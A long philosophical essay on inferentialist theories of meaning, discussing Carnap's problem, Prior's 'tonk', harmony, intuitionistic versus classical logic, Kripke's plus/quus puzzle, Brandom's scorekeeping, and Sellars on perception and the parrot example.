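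The example works even though nobody thinks that "true" means "provable in logic". Paseau imagines a very cautious speaker who accepts only theorems. She won't say that it is raining, but if asked to suppose that it is, she infers that it is raining or snowing, just as anyone else would. Her inferences seem correct, and the deviant valuation fits them.

She could also be less cautious. Suppose she accepts whatever follows from a weather station's records, which don't cover Cardiff on some day in 1720. If we count as true only what follows from the records, the same proof works. "It rained in Cardiff that day or it didn't" counts as true, though both its parts count as false.

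In *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants*, Raatikainen (2008) says that advocates of inferentialism had almost entirely ignored Carnap's result. He also considers whether deflationism could remove the problem. Deflationists hold that there is little more to say about truth than that "A" is true if and only if A, and false if and only if not A. These principles seem to give the right results for "not" and "or". For instance, if A is false, then not A, so "not A" is true.

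But the principles don't prevent a sentence from being both true and false. We could add that a sentence is true if and only if it is not false, though this uses "not", the word whose meaning the rules were supposed to fix. Raatikainen concludes that this moves the problem without solving it.

### Rules for denial

Carnap's own repair, according to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), was to add rules for refuting sentences to the usual rules for proving them, which excludes the valuation on which every sentence is true. He saw that defining refuting a sentence as proving its negation would not exclude this valuation, because the negation is true on it as well.

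Timothy Smiley revived the idea in "Rejection" (1996), and Ian Rumfitt developed it in "'Yes' and 'No'" (2000). In their systems, inferences connect answers to questions. "+A" stands for "Is it the case that A? Yes", and "−A" stands for "Is it the case that A? No". Philosophers call this approach bilateralism, because it treats assertion and denial as equally basic. The rules for "not" are:

- From −A, infer +(not A), and the reverse.
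- From +A, infer −(not A), and the reverse.

Other rules also cover denying an "or" sentence. We may infer −(A or B) from −A and −B together, and we may infer each of −A and −B from −(A or B).

Rumfitt takes "+A" to be correct if A is true, and "−A" to be correct if A is not true. If the rules never lead from correct answers to an incorrect one, they rule out both of Carnap's valuations. Suppose p is false. Then −p is correct, so +(not p) is correct and "not p" is true. A sentence and its negation therefore can't both be false. If p is true, then −(not p) is correct, so they can't both be true either. And if A and B are both false, then −(A or B) is correct, so "A or B" is false, which supplies the missing row of the truth table.

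This repair assumes that saying "no" is a different act from asserting a sentence with "not" in it. Gottlob Frege thought instead that denying that the concert was good is just asserting that it was not good, so "there is no need for a special sign for rejecting a thought". Bilateralists can reply that children refuse and reject things before they form negative sentences, and that we can put "not" inside an "if" clause but can't put the answer "no" there. The difference is plausible, but it doesn't follow that "not" gets its meaning from the act of saying "no".

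The repair also depends on what makes an answer correct. Suppose we count an answer as correct only if we can derive it without premises. Then neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer to "Is it raining in Cardiff?", yet the rules still never lead from correct answers to an incorrect one, for the same reason as before. To rule out this case, Rumfitt needs his assumption that "no" is correct whenever "yes" isn't. Perhaps this is part of what it is to answer "no". But then much of what the inferentialist wanted the rules for "not" to establish depends on a fact about denial.

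Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, worry instead that people may not actually reason this way. An inferentialist has to find the rules in speakers' practice, and can't choose a system just because it gives the right truth tables.

### Other repairs

Another option, also from Carnap, is to let an argument have several conclusions. An argument from "A or B" to the two conclusions A, B is good if the premise is never true while both conclusions are false. Adding this argument to the rules excludes the valuation on which only theorems are true. The implications in Hlobil and Brandom's model of "fragile" were of this kind, but their definition also relied on denial. Without denial, such arguments are hard to find in ordinary reasoning, where people usually argue for one thing at a time.

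A simpler suggestion is to require that the value of a complex sentence depend only on the values of its parts. This is a version of compositionality, which "p or q" and "p or not p" violate in the example above. *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) notes that this solution is already implicit in Carnap's book. To exclude the valuation on which everything is true, we also have to assume that at least one sentence is false. Murzi and Topey find both assumptions plausible but doubt that an inferentialist may use them, because they are claims about what sentences mean, not how people infer.

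Their own solution depends on what makes a rule valid. Some rules start from arguments rather than sentences. For example, the introduction rule for "if" lets us infer "if A, then B" when B follows from A. James Garson, in *What Logics Mean* (2013), distinguished two standards for such rules. On the global standard, if the starting arguments don't go from truth to falsehood on any valuation under consideration, the result must not do so either. On the local standard, this must hold for each valuation separately.

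The local standard excludes the deviant valuation. On that valuation, p is false, so the argument "p, therefore q" does not go from truth to falsehood. The rule for "if" therefore requires "if p, then q" to be true. But the valuation makes that sentence false because it is not a theorem, so the rule is not locally valid. Garson proved that on the local standard, the ordinary rules force all the classical truth tables, as long as at least one sentence is false.

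Murzi and Topey argue that this standard fits how people reason. Someone can find one argument compelling on condition that she finds another compelling, just as she can accept one sentence on condition that she accepts another. But the local standard is weaker than what we normally mean by "follows". In the case above, "p, therefore q" counts as an acceptable starting point merely because it isn't raining in Cardiff. This resembles the treatment of "if" on which Carnap's burnt match counted as soluble, so a critic could say that the standard presupposes the classical "if".

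Garson himself preferred the global standard. He proved that on it, the rules determine a different set of meanings, which belong to intuitionistic logic.

A further difficulty is that words such as "every" can obey their rules while ranging over only some things. Suppose that a community has names only for things in Europe, and that "everything" in its language ranges only over those things. Its speakers can still safely infer "Vesuvius is F" from "everything is F". Murzi and Topey reply, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, that speakers follow the rules in an open-ended way and would go on following them if someone added new names to the language. A name for a volcano in Chile would then reveal the restriction. Their proof of the general case needs more mathematics, but the idea is that rules which speakers would apply to anything can't favour some objects over others.

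### Tonk

Carnap's examples concern rules that determine too little. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior produced rules that determine too much. His paper "The Runabout Inference-Ticket" (1960) introduces a new word, "tonk", with these rules:

- Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
- Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

The introduction rule is half of the one for "or", and the elimination rule is half of the one for "and". If rules can give a word a meaning, it seems that these should give "tonk" one. But they let us prove anything from anything:

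1. Snow is white. (premise)
2. Snow is white tonk the Eiffel Tower is in Leeds. (from 1, by introduction)
3. The Eiffel Tower is in Leeds. (from 2, by elimination)

For any sentences A and B, whatever they are about, we can infer "A tonk B" from A, and then B from "A tonk B". Ryle had compared laws to season tickets for inferences, and Prior's ticket allows an inference from any sentence to any other.

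Trying to write a truth table for "tonk" shows what has gone wrong. Suppose A is true and B is false. "A tonk B" must then be true if the introduction rule preserves truth, but false if the elimination rule does. No truth table fits both rules, so the method that worked for "and" gives no result here.

An inferentialist who wants rules to determine truth conditions could say that rules give a word a meaning only if they preserve truth on some truth table. But Dummett and others who don't want to start from truth need a test based on inference itself.

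The derivation also depends on joining its two steps. Romero Rodríguez notes that "tonk" makes everything provable only if consequence is transitive, meaning that if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Without transitivity, we could accept both rules and still refuse to go from snow to the Eiffel Tower. Chaining inferences about padded vases also led to trouble, so it is worth taking seriously the possibility that inferences with everyday words are not transitive. Giving up transitivity in logic and mathematics would be a serious loss, because longer proofs are built by joining steps.

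### Proving nothing new

Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962 that we can't define a word by stating rules for it without considering the language we are adding it to. That language already has rules about what follows from what, and the new rules may conflict with them.

His test is that the new rules must give a conservative extension of the old language. This means that when neither the premises nor the conclusion contains the new word, the new rules let us derive the conclusion only if we could already derive it without them. "Tonk" fails, because its rules let us derive "The Eiffel Tower is in Leeds" from "Snow is white", which we couldn't do before. "And" passes, because anything its rules let us derive from "A and B" is a premise we needed to derive "A and B" in the first place.

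Belnap also wanted the rules to fix no more than one meaning. Suppose that someone adds "et" to English with exactly the rules for "and". From "A and B" we can infer A and B separately, and from these we can infer "A et B". We can infer "A and B" from "A et B" in the same way, so the two words are interchangeable. The rules for "and" therefore pass this test as well.

These tests use only facts about what follows from what, so an inferentialist can accept them. But whether a word passes the first test can depend on the language we start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also notes doubts about whether passing is enough to show that a word makes sense.

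The test also doesn't suit every part of the language. Carnap's rules for "current" fail it because they link the movement of a needle to an amount of silver, but physicists have good reason to keep the word. A defender can answer that a scientific word may let us infer new claims about the world, but a logical word shouldn't. If so, "tonk" fails as a logical word, but we can't use the same test to tell which nonlogical words have meaning.

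### Harmony

Gentzen had suggested a different answer a quarter-century before Prior raised the problem. In his view, introduction rules represent "as it were, the 'definitions' of the symbols concerned", and the elimination rules are consequences of these definitions. If so, we can't choose the two kinds of rule independently. An elimination rule may let us infer from a sentence only what the introduction rule required us to establish before inferring that sentence. Dummett called this fit between the rules "harmony".

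The rules for "and" illustrate it. Suppose that someone has a proof of A and a proof of B and then reasons as follows:

1. A (by the first proof)
2. B (by the second proof)
3. A and B (from 1 and 2, by introduction)
4. A (from 3, by elimination)

Steps 2 to 4 are a detour, since she already had A at step 1. We can cut them and keep the original proof of A. Logicians call this a reduction. It shows that the elimination rules for "and" are not too strong, because they only let her draw conclusions she could have reached without "and".

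"Tonk" has no such reduction. If someone goes from A to "A tonk B" and then to B, we can't cut the detour, because she had no proof of B before it.

Reduction doesn't exclude rules that are too weak. Suppose that a word had the introduction rule for "and" but only one elimination rule, for inferring A. Every detour would still reduce, but speakers would have to establish B before they could use the word and could then never get B back. To exclude such cases, we also ask for an expansion. For "and" it goes like this:

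1. A and B
2. A (from 1, by elimination)
3. B (from 1, by elimination)
4. A and B (from 2 and 3, by introduction)

The expansion is longer than the original proof and proves nothing new, but it shows that the elimination rules recover everything that the introduction rule requires. On Murzi and Steinberger's account, rules are in harmony if they allow both a reduction and an expansion.

Rules that are too weak also turn up in serious logical systems. *Tableaux Rules for Theories of Definite Descriptions in Positive Free Logic* (2026) examines phrases of the form "the F" in a logic that allows names for things that don't exist. In one system, we can conclude that a thing is the F only if we have established that it exists, but no elimination rule lets us infer "this exists" from "this is the F". The paper therefore says that the rules are not in harmony, and notes that a related logic has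 an extra elimination rule for this step. It also calls harmony "suggestive but difficult to spell out", and philosophers have proposed several definitions besides the one above.

One reason to want harmony is that logic shouldn't by itself settle questions about snow or towers. Another is Dummett's Fundamental Assumption, that if we can establish a sentence whose main word is logical, we could establish it by an argument ending with that word's introduction rule. If this is right, whatever follows from the sentence must follow from the grounds for introducing it, and vice versa.

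The assumption is plausible for "and" but less so for "or". A witness may see one of two identical twins leave a shop and know that it was Tim or Tom, without knowing which. She didn't reach her belief through the introduction rule for "or". Dummett could say that a better-placed witness would have used that rule. But then the rules describe what someone could establish in a better position rather than what this speaker does.

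### The dispute over classical logic

Harmony excludes "tonk", but it also seems to exclude the classical rule that "not not A" implies A, which most people accept. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's views about proof, does not include this rule. Intuitionists explain logical words by what counts as proving sentences that contain them. For them, to prove "A or B" is to prove A or to prove B, so they won't assert "p or not p" about a mathematical question that nobody can settle.

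The intuitionistic rules for "not" are in harmony. The introduction rule lets us infer "not A" once we have shown that A leads to a contradiction. The elimination rule lets us derive a contradiction from A and "not A", which is exactly what the introduction rule required us to show. The classical rule that leads from "not not A" to A doesn't fit this pattern. To introduce "not not A", we have to show that "not A" leads to a contradiction. That is not yet a proof of A, so the classical rule seems to let us infer more than we have shown.

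The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce discovered a law that causes a similar problem for Belnap's test:

If (if (if A, then B), then A), then A.

It is true on every row of the classical truth tables, and its only logical word is "if". But the usual rules for "if" are not enough to prove it. With classical "not" we can prove it in a few steps:

1. Suppose that if (if A, then B), then A.
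2. Suppose also that not A.
3. On these suppositions, A would give a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So if A, then B.
4. From 1 and 3 we get A, which contradicts 2.
5. So not not A, and therefore A.

Adding classical "not" to a language that has only "if" thus lets us prove statements that use only "if" and that we couldn't prove before. This is the same kind of failure as with "tonk", though far less dramatic. Hjortland and Standefer report that Dummett, the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz and others concluded that the classical rules for "not" fail to give it any content.

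That conclusion depends on how we write the rules. In the bilateral system, −(not A) follows from +A, and +A follows from −(not A), so the second rule gives back exactly what the first requires. We can also derive the classical rule by inferring −(not A) from +(not not A), and then +A from −(not A). Murzi and Steinberger say that with rules for denial, classical logic is as respectable as intuitionistic logic by the standards of harmony. Allowing several conclusions has a similar effect, and lets us prove Peirce's law with the rules for "if" alone.

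An intuitionist can still object to the way the bilateral system links assertion and denial. To prove "p or not p", we suppose that we deny it. Then we must deny both p and "not p". Denying "not p" lets us assert p, which clashes with denying p. So denying "p or not p" leads to absurdity, and we conclude that we may assert it. This last step depends on the general principle that we may assert anything we can't coherently deny. The principle is not an introduction or elimination rule for any word, so the test of harmony doesn't apply to it. An intuitionist will reject it for much the same reason that she rejects the step from "not not A" to A.

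### Recent work in proof-theoretic semantics

Philosophers and logicians who develop Gentzen's idea mathematically call their field proof-theoretic semantics. Much recent work in it uses bases, which are sets of rules for simple sentences, such as a rule for inferring "Tammy is a vixen" from "Tammy is a fox" and "Tammy is female". Further definitions, which don't use truth tables, specify when a base supports sentences with "and", "or" and the other logical words. An argument is valid if every base that supports its premises also supports its conclusion.

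The Swedish philosopher Tor Sandqvist gave an account of this kind for part of classical logic in 2009, and a simpler and more complete one for all of intuitionistic propositional logic in 2015. *Effects of the Strict-Tolerant Approach on Intuitionistic and Minimal Logic* (2025) likewise describes a "remarkable affinity" between inference-based semantics and intuitionistic logic, while noting that classical versions exist.

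Gheorghiu and Buzoku (2025), in *Classical Logic as Intuitionistic Logic with Duality*, try to give classical logic an equally simple foundation. They use assertion and denial, but only for simple sentences. We can assert or deny that the concert is good, and words like "and" and "if" then organise these acts into patterns of reasoning. The logical words keep their intuitionistic definitions. Two principles about simple sentences produce classical logic:

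- Asserting and denying the same thing is absurd.
- Whatever follows from asserting something, and also follows from denying it, follows outright.

Gheorghiu and Buzoku prove that this gives exactly classical logic, using methods an intuitionist would accept. This matters because Dummett had doubted that anyone could make sense of classical reasoning without assuming that every sentence is already true or false. But an intuitionist need not accept the second principle itself. If we have no way to settle whether p, she will ask why we are entitled to C just because it follows from either answer.

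A system without that principle shows why it matters. *Bilateral base-extension semantics* (Barroso-Nascimento and Osório, 2025) allows bases to contain rules for proving simple sentences and separate rules for refuting them. The resulting semantics matches 2Int, a logic that extends intuitionistic logic with a parallel treatment of refutation. It does not match classical logic, which needs more than separate rules for denial. Classical logic also needs the claim that assertion and denial together cover every case.

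In *Inference-Behaviour Semantics for All\* Connectives in Two-Dimensional Sequent Calculi*, Nagler (2026) doubts that bases are a neutral way to compare the two logics. Nagler thinks bases favour intuitionistic logic by design, because their definitions closely follow the elimination rules of natural deduction. They also give the same word different definitions in different logics. If a classical and an intuitionistic reasoner mean different things by "or", they may not be disagreeing when one asserts "p or not p" and the other refuses to.

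Nagler instead looks for the smallest set of rules that defines a word, leaving out general assumptions about how arguments work, such as whether we may use a premise twice. Nagler checks all 10,816 possible pairs of rules within certain limits of complexity. Only 150 pass tests like Belnap's, which require that the rules prove nothing new in the old vocabulary and define no more than one word. Among these, Nagler finds 21 distinct meanings, all of which belong to known logical words or to variants such as "if" with its parts reversed.

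On this account, intuitionistic "not", "or" and "if" each have half the meaning of their classical counterparts. For "not", the other half belongs to a mirror-image negation from a logic in which refutation has the role that proof has for intuitionists. The intuitionist and the classical reasoner would then share part of what they mean by "not", which leaves them something to disagree about. Since both parts of the classical meaning pass the tests, it would also be wrong to say that the intuitionist has found the real meaning of "not" and that the classical reasoner has added something illegitimate.

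## "Plus": are the inferences those people make or those they ought to make?

The rules for "and" apply to any two sentences, but a speaker uses the word only a limited number of times and sometimes gets it wrong, so her usage may not settle which rules she follows. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using "plus" as the example, following Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke found the problem in Wittgenstein's later work, though Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Kripke did not insist that his interpretation was accurate.

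### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ada has added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5 if she wants to use "plus" as she always has. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he claims that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

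Everything Ada has ever done with "plus" fits both functions.

Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Ada must make it false, and the sceptic lets her cite anything she has ever done, said or thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this fact must determine that she meant plus and not quus, and must also show why she ought to answer 125.

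Ada might reply that she learned a method. To add 68 and 57, she can count out 68 marbles and another 57, push the two heaps together and count all the marbles. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she has always meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule too.

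The problem doesn't depend on numbers. Kripke also invented "tabair", which applies to tables anywhere except the base of the Eiffel Tower, and to chairs only there. If Ada has never seen a table there, all her uses of "table" fit "tabair" equally well.

### What Ada would say

Defenders of dispositional versions can point out that what Ada means depends on what she would do as well as on what she has done. Even before she met numbers this large, she would have inferred "125 people have booked" from "68 people booked by phone" and "57 others booked online", a disposition that fits plus and not quus.

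Some numbers are so long that Ada would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with plus for every pair she could add and to give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both functions.

Mistakes are another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means plus and gets the answer wrong. But if he means whatever function his answers follow, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.

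Kripke's main complaint was that dispositions concern what Ada would say, while meaning concerns what she should say. If she means plus, she should answer 125 even when she is so tired that she would answer 115.

Paul Boghossian has pointed out that these objections apply to causal theories of meaning as well as to inferential ones, so Fodor's informational semantics has no advantage here.

Simon Blackburn replied to the problem of long numbers by comparing a person to a fragile glass. The glass has a disposition to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Perhaps Ada has a disposition to add numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answered that the glass could keep its structure on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ada might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat the chess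 champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to do so now.

*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) sets out a more recent reply by Jared Warren, which doesn't require imagining people with giant brains. People add long numbers column by column. In each column, Ada adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, all of which she can manage. For any two numbers, however long, she is disposed to carry out each step of the sum correctly, even if she couldn't live long enough to finish. Warren counts this as a composite disposition to give the right answer.

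This reply is better than Blackburn's because it relies only on abilities Ada has. But it assumes that the ordinary way of combining her steps is the relevant one. The sceptic could propose a procedure that matches the ordinary one for the first trillion columns and then changes, and Ada will never reach the column where the two differ.

To deal with mistakes, Warren counts only the answers Ada would nearly always give, and would keep giving if she checked them, when nothing interferes with her thinking. This excludes answers she gives when drunk or exhausted. Guardo asks why the dispositions Warren counts should fix her meaning when she is also disposed to answer differently when drunk. Warren can't say the sober answers are the right ones, because which answers are right depends on what she means. Guardo contrasts this with neuroscience, where someone who locates general knowledge in the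 neocortex can cite brain scans and patients with brain damage as evidence that this region matters. Warren's conditions pick out the answers we already think are correct, but it is harder to say what else is special about them.

Some philosophers therefore bring in something besides dispositions. David Lewis thought adding is more natural than quadding, since someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big. He concluded that "plus" is more likely to mean addition. According to Verheggen, James Shaw makes a similar proposal using only our ordinary notion of regularity. Both agree with the common reaction that quus is a silly thing to mean. Boghossian objects to Lewis that it is unclear how the naturalness of physical properties such as electric charge could carry over to mathematical functions.

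### From "plus" to "successor"

Chalmers thinks that Kripke's problem defeats only those who want to explain every concept by dispositions to infer. His own theory takes a few basic concepts as given and uses inferences to explain the rest. He suggests defining "plus" from basic concepts such as "integer" and "successor", where the successor of a number is the next number. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, the usual definition has two rules, with S(n) for the successor of n:

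a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The second rule lets Ada infer that 68 + 57 is the successor of 68 + 56, which is the successor of 68 + 55, and so on down to 68 + 0. By the first rule, 68 + 0 is 68, so 68 + 57 is the number 57 places after 68, which is 125.

Quus breaks both rules. 57 quus 0 should be 57, but it is 5. 56 quus 56 is 112, so 56 quus 57 should be the successor of 112, which is 113, but it is also 5. So if Ada is disposed to reason by the two rules, she means plus and not quus, and she doesn't need a separate disposition for every sum.

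The sceptic will now ask what makes Ada's word "successor" stand for the next number. Let N be a number larger than any that anyone will ever reach. All of her counting fits a function that takes each number below N to the next one, but takes N and every later number to the number two places after it. If she means this function by "successor", the same two rules make the sum of N and 1 the number two places after N.

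Chalmers is unsure what fixes the content of the basic concepts. He considers whether we have a kind of direct intellectual awareness of what concepts like "successor" stand for, or whether these concepts get their content from inferential roles of their own. If those roles consist of dispositions, the problem of finite dispositions returns. Direct awareness would avoid that problem, but it resembles the proposal that meaning plus is a primitive state of mind, which Kripke considered desperate. He could not see how a finite mind could be in a state that already covers infinitely many sums. So the definition mostly moves the problem to "successor". This is still an advance, because solving the problem for "successor" would also solve it for "plus" and for every other word we can define in the same way.

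### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's normative version starts from the inferences people ought to make, so mistakes are less of a problem for it. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach, 2012) explains how Brandom arrives at it. Brandom denies that people need an explicit rule in mind to be right or wrong, because they can also apply a rule rightly or wrongly and would then need another rule for applying it. He also denies that being right is just keeping to a regular pattern, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many patterns. He concludes that the norms must be implicit in what people do, especially in treating each other's remarks as correct or incorrect.

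Assertions are the remarks that matter most. Brandom (2018) holds in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that to understand an assertion is to know what the speaker has committed herself to by making it, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it.

Suppose that Ada and Ben are putting out chairs for a concert, and Ada says that they need 125. She has now made a commitment: she is responsible for this claim and for whatever follows from it, such as that 110 chairs would be too few. Ben asks why they need so many. Ada is still committed to her claim, but his challenge puts her entitlement to it, her right to make the claim, in doubt. She says that 68 people booked by phone and 57 others booked online. If she is entitled to these two claims, she is also entitled to her original claim. Ben accepts her reason and can now tell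 the caretaker that they need 125 chairs. If the caretaker asks why, Ben can refer him to Ada.

Ada then says that ten rows of twelve will be enough. That makes 120 chairs, so this claim is incompatible with her earlier one. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People often make incompatible commitments, but they are entitled to neither as long as they keep both.

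Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score of all the others. Ben's score for Ada now looks like this:

| Claim | Is Ada committed to it? | Is she entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 68 people booked by phone | yes, she said so | yes, Ben has no reason to doubt it |
| 57 others booked online | yes, she said so | yes, Ben has no reason to doubt it |
| They need 125 chairs | yes, she said so | not any more, because she has also said that 120 are enough |
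| They need more than 120 chairs | yes, though she hasn't noticed | no, because she has said that 120 are enough |
| 120 chairs are enough | yes, she said so | no, it is incompatible with needing 125 |

If Ada withdraws her claim that 120 chairs are enough, she will again be entitled to say that they need 125, because the bookings support it.

On this account, the role of "plus" is how sentences containing it change the score. Anyone committed to there being 68 bookings plus 57 others is committed to there being 125, whether or not she does the sum. Ada is committed to needing more than 120 chairs even though she has just denied it. Smith is committed to 38 even when he answers 28, so Brandom can say that Smith means plus and has made a mistake.

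Kripke's sceptic can still ask about sums that nobody has scored. Ben and the caretaker have also met only finitely many numbers, so all the scores they have kept fit both plus and some version of quus. Brandom has to answer that the practice commits Ada to the sum because that is the correct way to keep score, and critics have asked what makes it correct.

### Do the norms depend on the meaning?

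The natural explanation of why Ada ought to conclude that there are 125 bookings is that "plus" means plus. If it meant quus, she ought to conclude that there are five. If so, the meaning explains the norm, and the norm can't be what gives the word its meaning. Chalmers considers this by far the most important objection to normative versions.

Kripke's claim that meaning is normative doesn't help Brandom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, distinguishes norms that result from a word's meaning from norms that determine it. Kripke's "ought" results from meaning. A referential theorist can agree that Ada ought to answer 125, given that "plus" stands for addition and she wants to tell the truth. Brandom needs norms that determine meaning, which must be in force before "plus" means anything.

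Norms can sometimes come before meaning. In chess, being a bishop just is being a piece that players may move only diagonally, so the rule doesn't depend on anything the bishop already means. But people can write down the rules of chess in a language they already understand, and nobody could introduce a whole first language that way.

*Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) describes Wilfrid Sellars's partial answer to this. Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A small child can't follow the instruction "answer 4 when someone asks for 2 plus 2" before she understands "plus". But her parents can think that she ought to be someone who answers 4, and train her until she is. This explains how a child can come under a norm before she understands it, but not where the norm came from,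 since her parents already understand the word.

Gideon Rosen put the difficulty to Brandom as a dilemma in 1997. Brandom explains norms by people's practical attitudes, such as Ben's treating a remark as correct. If these attitudes are only dispositions to reward some remarks and punish others, they produce regular behaviour, which fits infinitely many norms. If they are attitudes that people adopt correctly, the account uses the notion it was supposed to explain. Rosen compared the account on this second reading to the statement that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is "correctly attributed to Vermeer", which is true but doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer.

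Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody can describe Brandom's practices without assuming content. To assert is to assert that something is so, and a reason is a reason for a particular claim. If we described the conversation about the chairs without assuming that the words meant anything, we would be describing two people making noises and moving furniture. It would be hard to say which noises were challenges, let alone what they challenged.

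Brandom replies that he never meant to build norms out of norm-free behaviour. In *Making It Explicit* he writes, "We are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons." When he says that a practice commits Ada to 125, he is keeping score himself, as someone who also gives and asks for reasons. This avoids the mere-regularity half of Rosen's dilemma but seems to accept the circularity.

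Kiesselbach argues that the circle is a feature of the practice and not a flaw in the explanation. When Ben tells Ada that she ought to have said 38, he expresses his attitude and tends to bring hers closer to it. Her corrections affect him in the same way, so their attitudes converge over time. A philosopher who says what the practice requires is making another remark of this kind. On this view, the purpose of words like "ought" and "rule" is to coordinate people's responses. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also finds a reading of Brandom that avoids both halves of the dilemma, but only by correcting Brandom's own account of what he is doing.

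Kiesselbach gives a plausible explanation of why people talk about what others ought to say. It doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because people who converge on every sum they ever discuss could still be converging on either plus or quus. So Brandom's theory can explain a sentence's meaning by its connections with other sentences, for people who already treat each other as right and wrong, but it doesn't explain how meaning first arose. Chalmers would find that disappointing, because he wants inferential roles to help explain how thoughts come to be about anything, though Brandom can answer that nobody else has explained this either.

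### The same charge against dispositions

A parallel argument applies to dispositional versions. Chalmers attributes it to Robert Cummins, Fodor and Bar Luzon. It seems that Ada is disposed to infer that there are 125 bookings because of what she means by "plus". If so, the disposition can't also be what gives the word its meaning.

Chalmers thinks that, at least for the inferences that fix a word's meaning, Ada's disposition explains what she means, and not the other way round. He thinks more basic psychological facts explain the disposition. He admits that this view goes against common sense, but thinks common sense could be wrong about what causes people's inferences. He doesn't think defenders of normative versions can say the same, because it is hard to see how there could be an inference that Ada ought to make regardless of what her words meant.

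We may not even have to give up much common sense. People say that a vase broke because it was fragile, although being fragile is roughly being disposed to break, and flaws in the glass caused the break. In the same way, "Ada said 125 because she meant plus" could be true even if what caused her answer was something in her brain that we could describe without mentioning meaning.

It is still unclear how a disposition could make an inference one that Ada ought to make. Chalmers says he has no full answer, but he likes the suggestion that inferences which fix a word's meaning are guaranteed to preserve truth, and that this is enough to justify them. On this view, Ada's dispositions give "plus" its meaning, and that meaning determines what she ought to infer, even when she would get it wrong. The proposal can work only if her dispositions, together with the basic concepts, already distinguish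 plus from quus, so it depends on what fixes the meaning of "successor".

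## "Red": words tied to perception, and speakers who have never seen colour

Ada can add 68 and 57 with her eyes shut, but she normally has to look at a cup to find out whether it is red. She sees the colour rather than inferring it. Words like "red" therefore seem to suit the referential theory, since speakers can see the colour that the word stands for. Inferentialists answer that responding to red things with the right word is not enough to understand "red".

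### The parrot and the thermostat

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and only then. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has several times introduced his views by asking how such a parrot differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. The parrot may be just as reliable as the person. A thermostat also reliably turns on the heating whenever the room is cold, but nobody thinks it has the concept of cold.

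Brandom's answer comes from Sellars. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says Sellars thought that an observer needs both a reliable disposition to respond to red things, which the parrot has, and a place for her response among reasons and inferences, which makes it a judgement. When Ada calls a cup red, she treats this as following from its being scarlet, as implying that it is coloured, and as ruling out its being green. In a passage from *Making It Explicit* that O'Shea quotes, Brandom points out that the parrot does none of this.

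It is easy to agree that reliability isn't enough, but harder to show that the parrot fails to understand "red" because it lacks the inferences. Suppose the trainer also teaches the parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red", and "wrong" when someone calls a red cup green. Few people would think it now understood "red", so an inference has to be more than a habit of following one noise with another. Sellars required that someone who knows a cup is red be able to justify the claim, and the parrot can't give "it's scarlet" as a reason for anything.

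Atomists such as Fodor can agree that the parrot doesn't understand the word but explain this differently. On their view, the squawk may be a trained reflex with no mental symbol behind it. A creature with a symbol that had the right causal connection to red things would have the concept of red, even if it had no concept of scarlet, green or colour. A toddler who hands over the red bricks when asked for them, but hasn't learned the word "colour", seems to think about red without making the inferences on Brandom's list.

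Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, reports that Brandom considers it almost uncontroversial that having a concept requires making some inferences, with Fodor among the few who disagree. The toddler makes Fodor's position look less eccentric than that suggests. But she still makes some inferences, such as expecting the next red brick to be heavy if all the red ones so far have been. Her case shows that having the concept doesn't require Brandom's particular inferences, but it doesn't show that she could have the concept without making any.

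To reach the stronger conclusion, an atomist has to describe a creature whose symbol for red never leads to another thought, and then say how that symbol differs from the metal strip in a thermostat, which also has a reliable causal connection to temperature. The inferentialist's difficulty is to say which inferences the toddler couldn't do without.

### Entry and exit moves

Inferentialists don't deny that looking matters to "red". Sellars distinguished three kinds of step that people learn to make with a language:

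| Step | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry move | a situation the speaker perceives | a judgement | Ada sees a traffic light and judges that it is red |
| Inference | a judgement | another judgement | From "The light is red", she infers "The light is not green" |
| Exit move | an intention | an action | She intends to stop, and brakes |

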